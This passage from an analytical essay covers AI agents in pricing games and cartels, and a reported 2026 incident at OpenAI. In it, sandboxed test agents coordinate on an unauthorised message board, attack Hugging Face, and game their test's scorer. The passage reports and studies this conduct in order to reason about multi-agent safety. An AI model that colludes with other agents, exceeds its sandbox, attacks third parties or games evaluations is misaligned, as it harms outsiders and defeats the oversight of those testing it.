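| | Shop 2 charges \$3 | Shop 2 charges \$2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 charges \$3 | 0, 0 | −100, 100 |
| Shop 1 charges \$2 | 100, −100 | 0, 0 |

The game is now zero-sum. Moving together from \$2 to \$3 gains the shops nothing, because each cares only about the difference between their profits. Repeating the game can't support a cartel either, since there is no joint gain to protect. A shop would propose one only to undercut a rival that believed the proposal.

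When three competitors care only about their rank, two of them can still cooperate to get ahead of the third. But an agreement that raises all three competitors' profits equally has no value to any of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour over the \$2.15 floor fits this goal very well, but it also fits the goal of simply making money. If three machines share the customers equally at \$2.15, each earns about 22 cents for every customer at the location. A machine that attracts all of them at \$2.14 earns 64 cents per customer, at least until the others respond. So we can't tell from the broken agreements alone which goal the models pursued, and the July games may exaggerate how readily agents would betray a cartel if they were told only to make money. To find out, researchers could run the same games with each goal in the prompt and compare how many agreements last.

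### Agents that help the group at their own expense

A self-interested agent is an unreliable member of a cartel, which gives outsiders some protection. Outsiders would lose that protection if agents were willing to make sacrifices for one another. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests that this can happen.

While OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, each in its own isolated environment, many of them coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the evaluation organisation METR and from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the agents' behaviour and motives. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.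 Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it.

For the agents, this resembled a public goods game, because each could use what the others posted without contributing anything. Many contributed anyway, which might have been self-interested if they expected others to improve on their work and share the results. That explanation doesn't cover METR's cases of agents that gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

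A group can gain much more from such a sacrifice than it loses. Suppose that an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding alone, but can give up that chance to raise each of 1,199 other agents' chances by a tenth of a percentage point. The group would gain about 1.2 expected successes and lose 0.1. The agent would make this trade if it maximised welfare, but not if it maximised its own payoff.

Several explanations could reconcile this with the assumption that each agent pursues its own payoff. A trained agent can have habits that its rewards never selected for or against. If the agents had rarely or never shared a message board in training, they would have had little chance to learn that helping lowers their own payoff. Language models also learn to be helpful, and may treat a request from another agent much as they would treat one from a user. Or an agent may have taken the group's success as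 its task and maximised that instead of the payoff the test assigned to it.

The agents' own statements aren't enough to decide between these explanations, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its choice. An experiment could vary how much of its own payoff an agent gives up by contributing. Agents that help out of habit should keep contributing as that amount rises, while agents that expect something in return should stop.

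The incident happened once, with one company's models, so we can't infer from it how common such sacrifices are. But it does show that designers shouldn't rely on rivalry between agents as a safeguard. For instance, a regulator that hopes to break up a cartel by rewarding the first member to report it is relying on each member to put its own payoff first.
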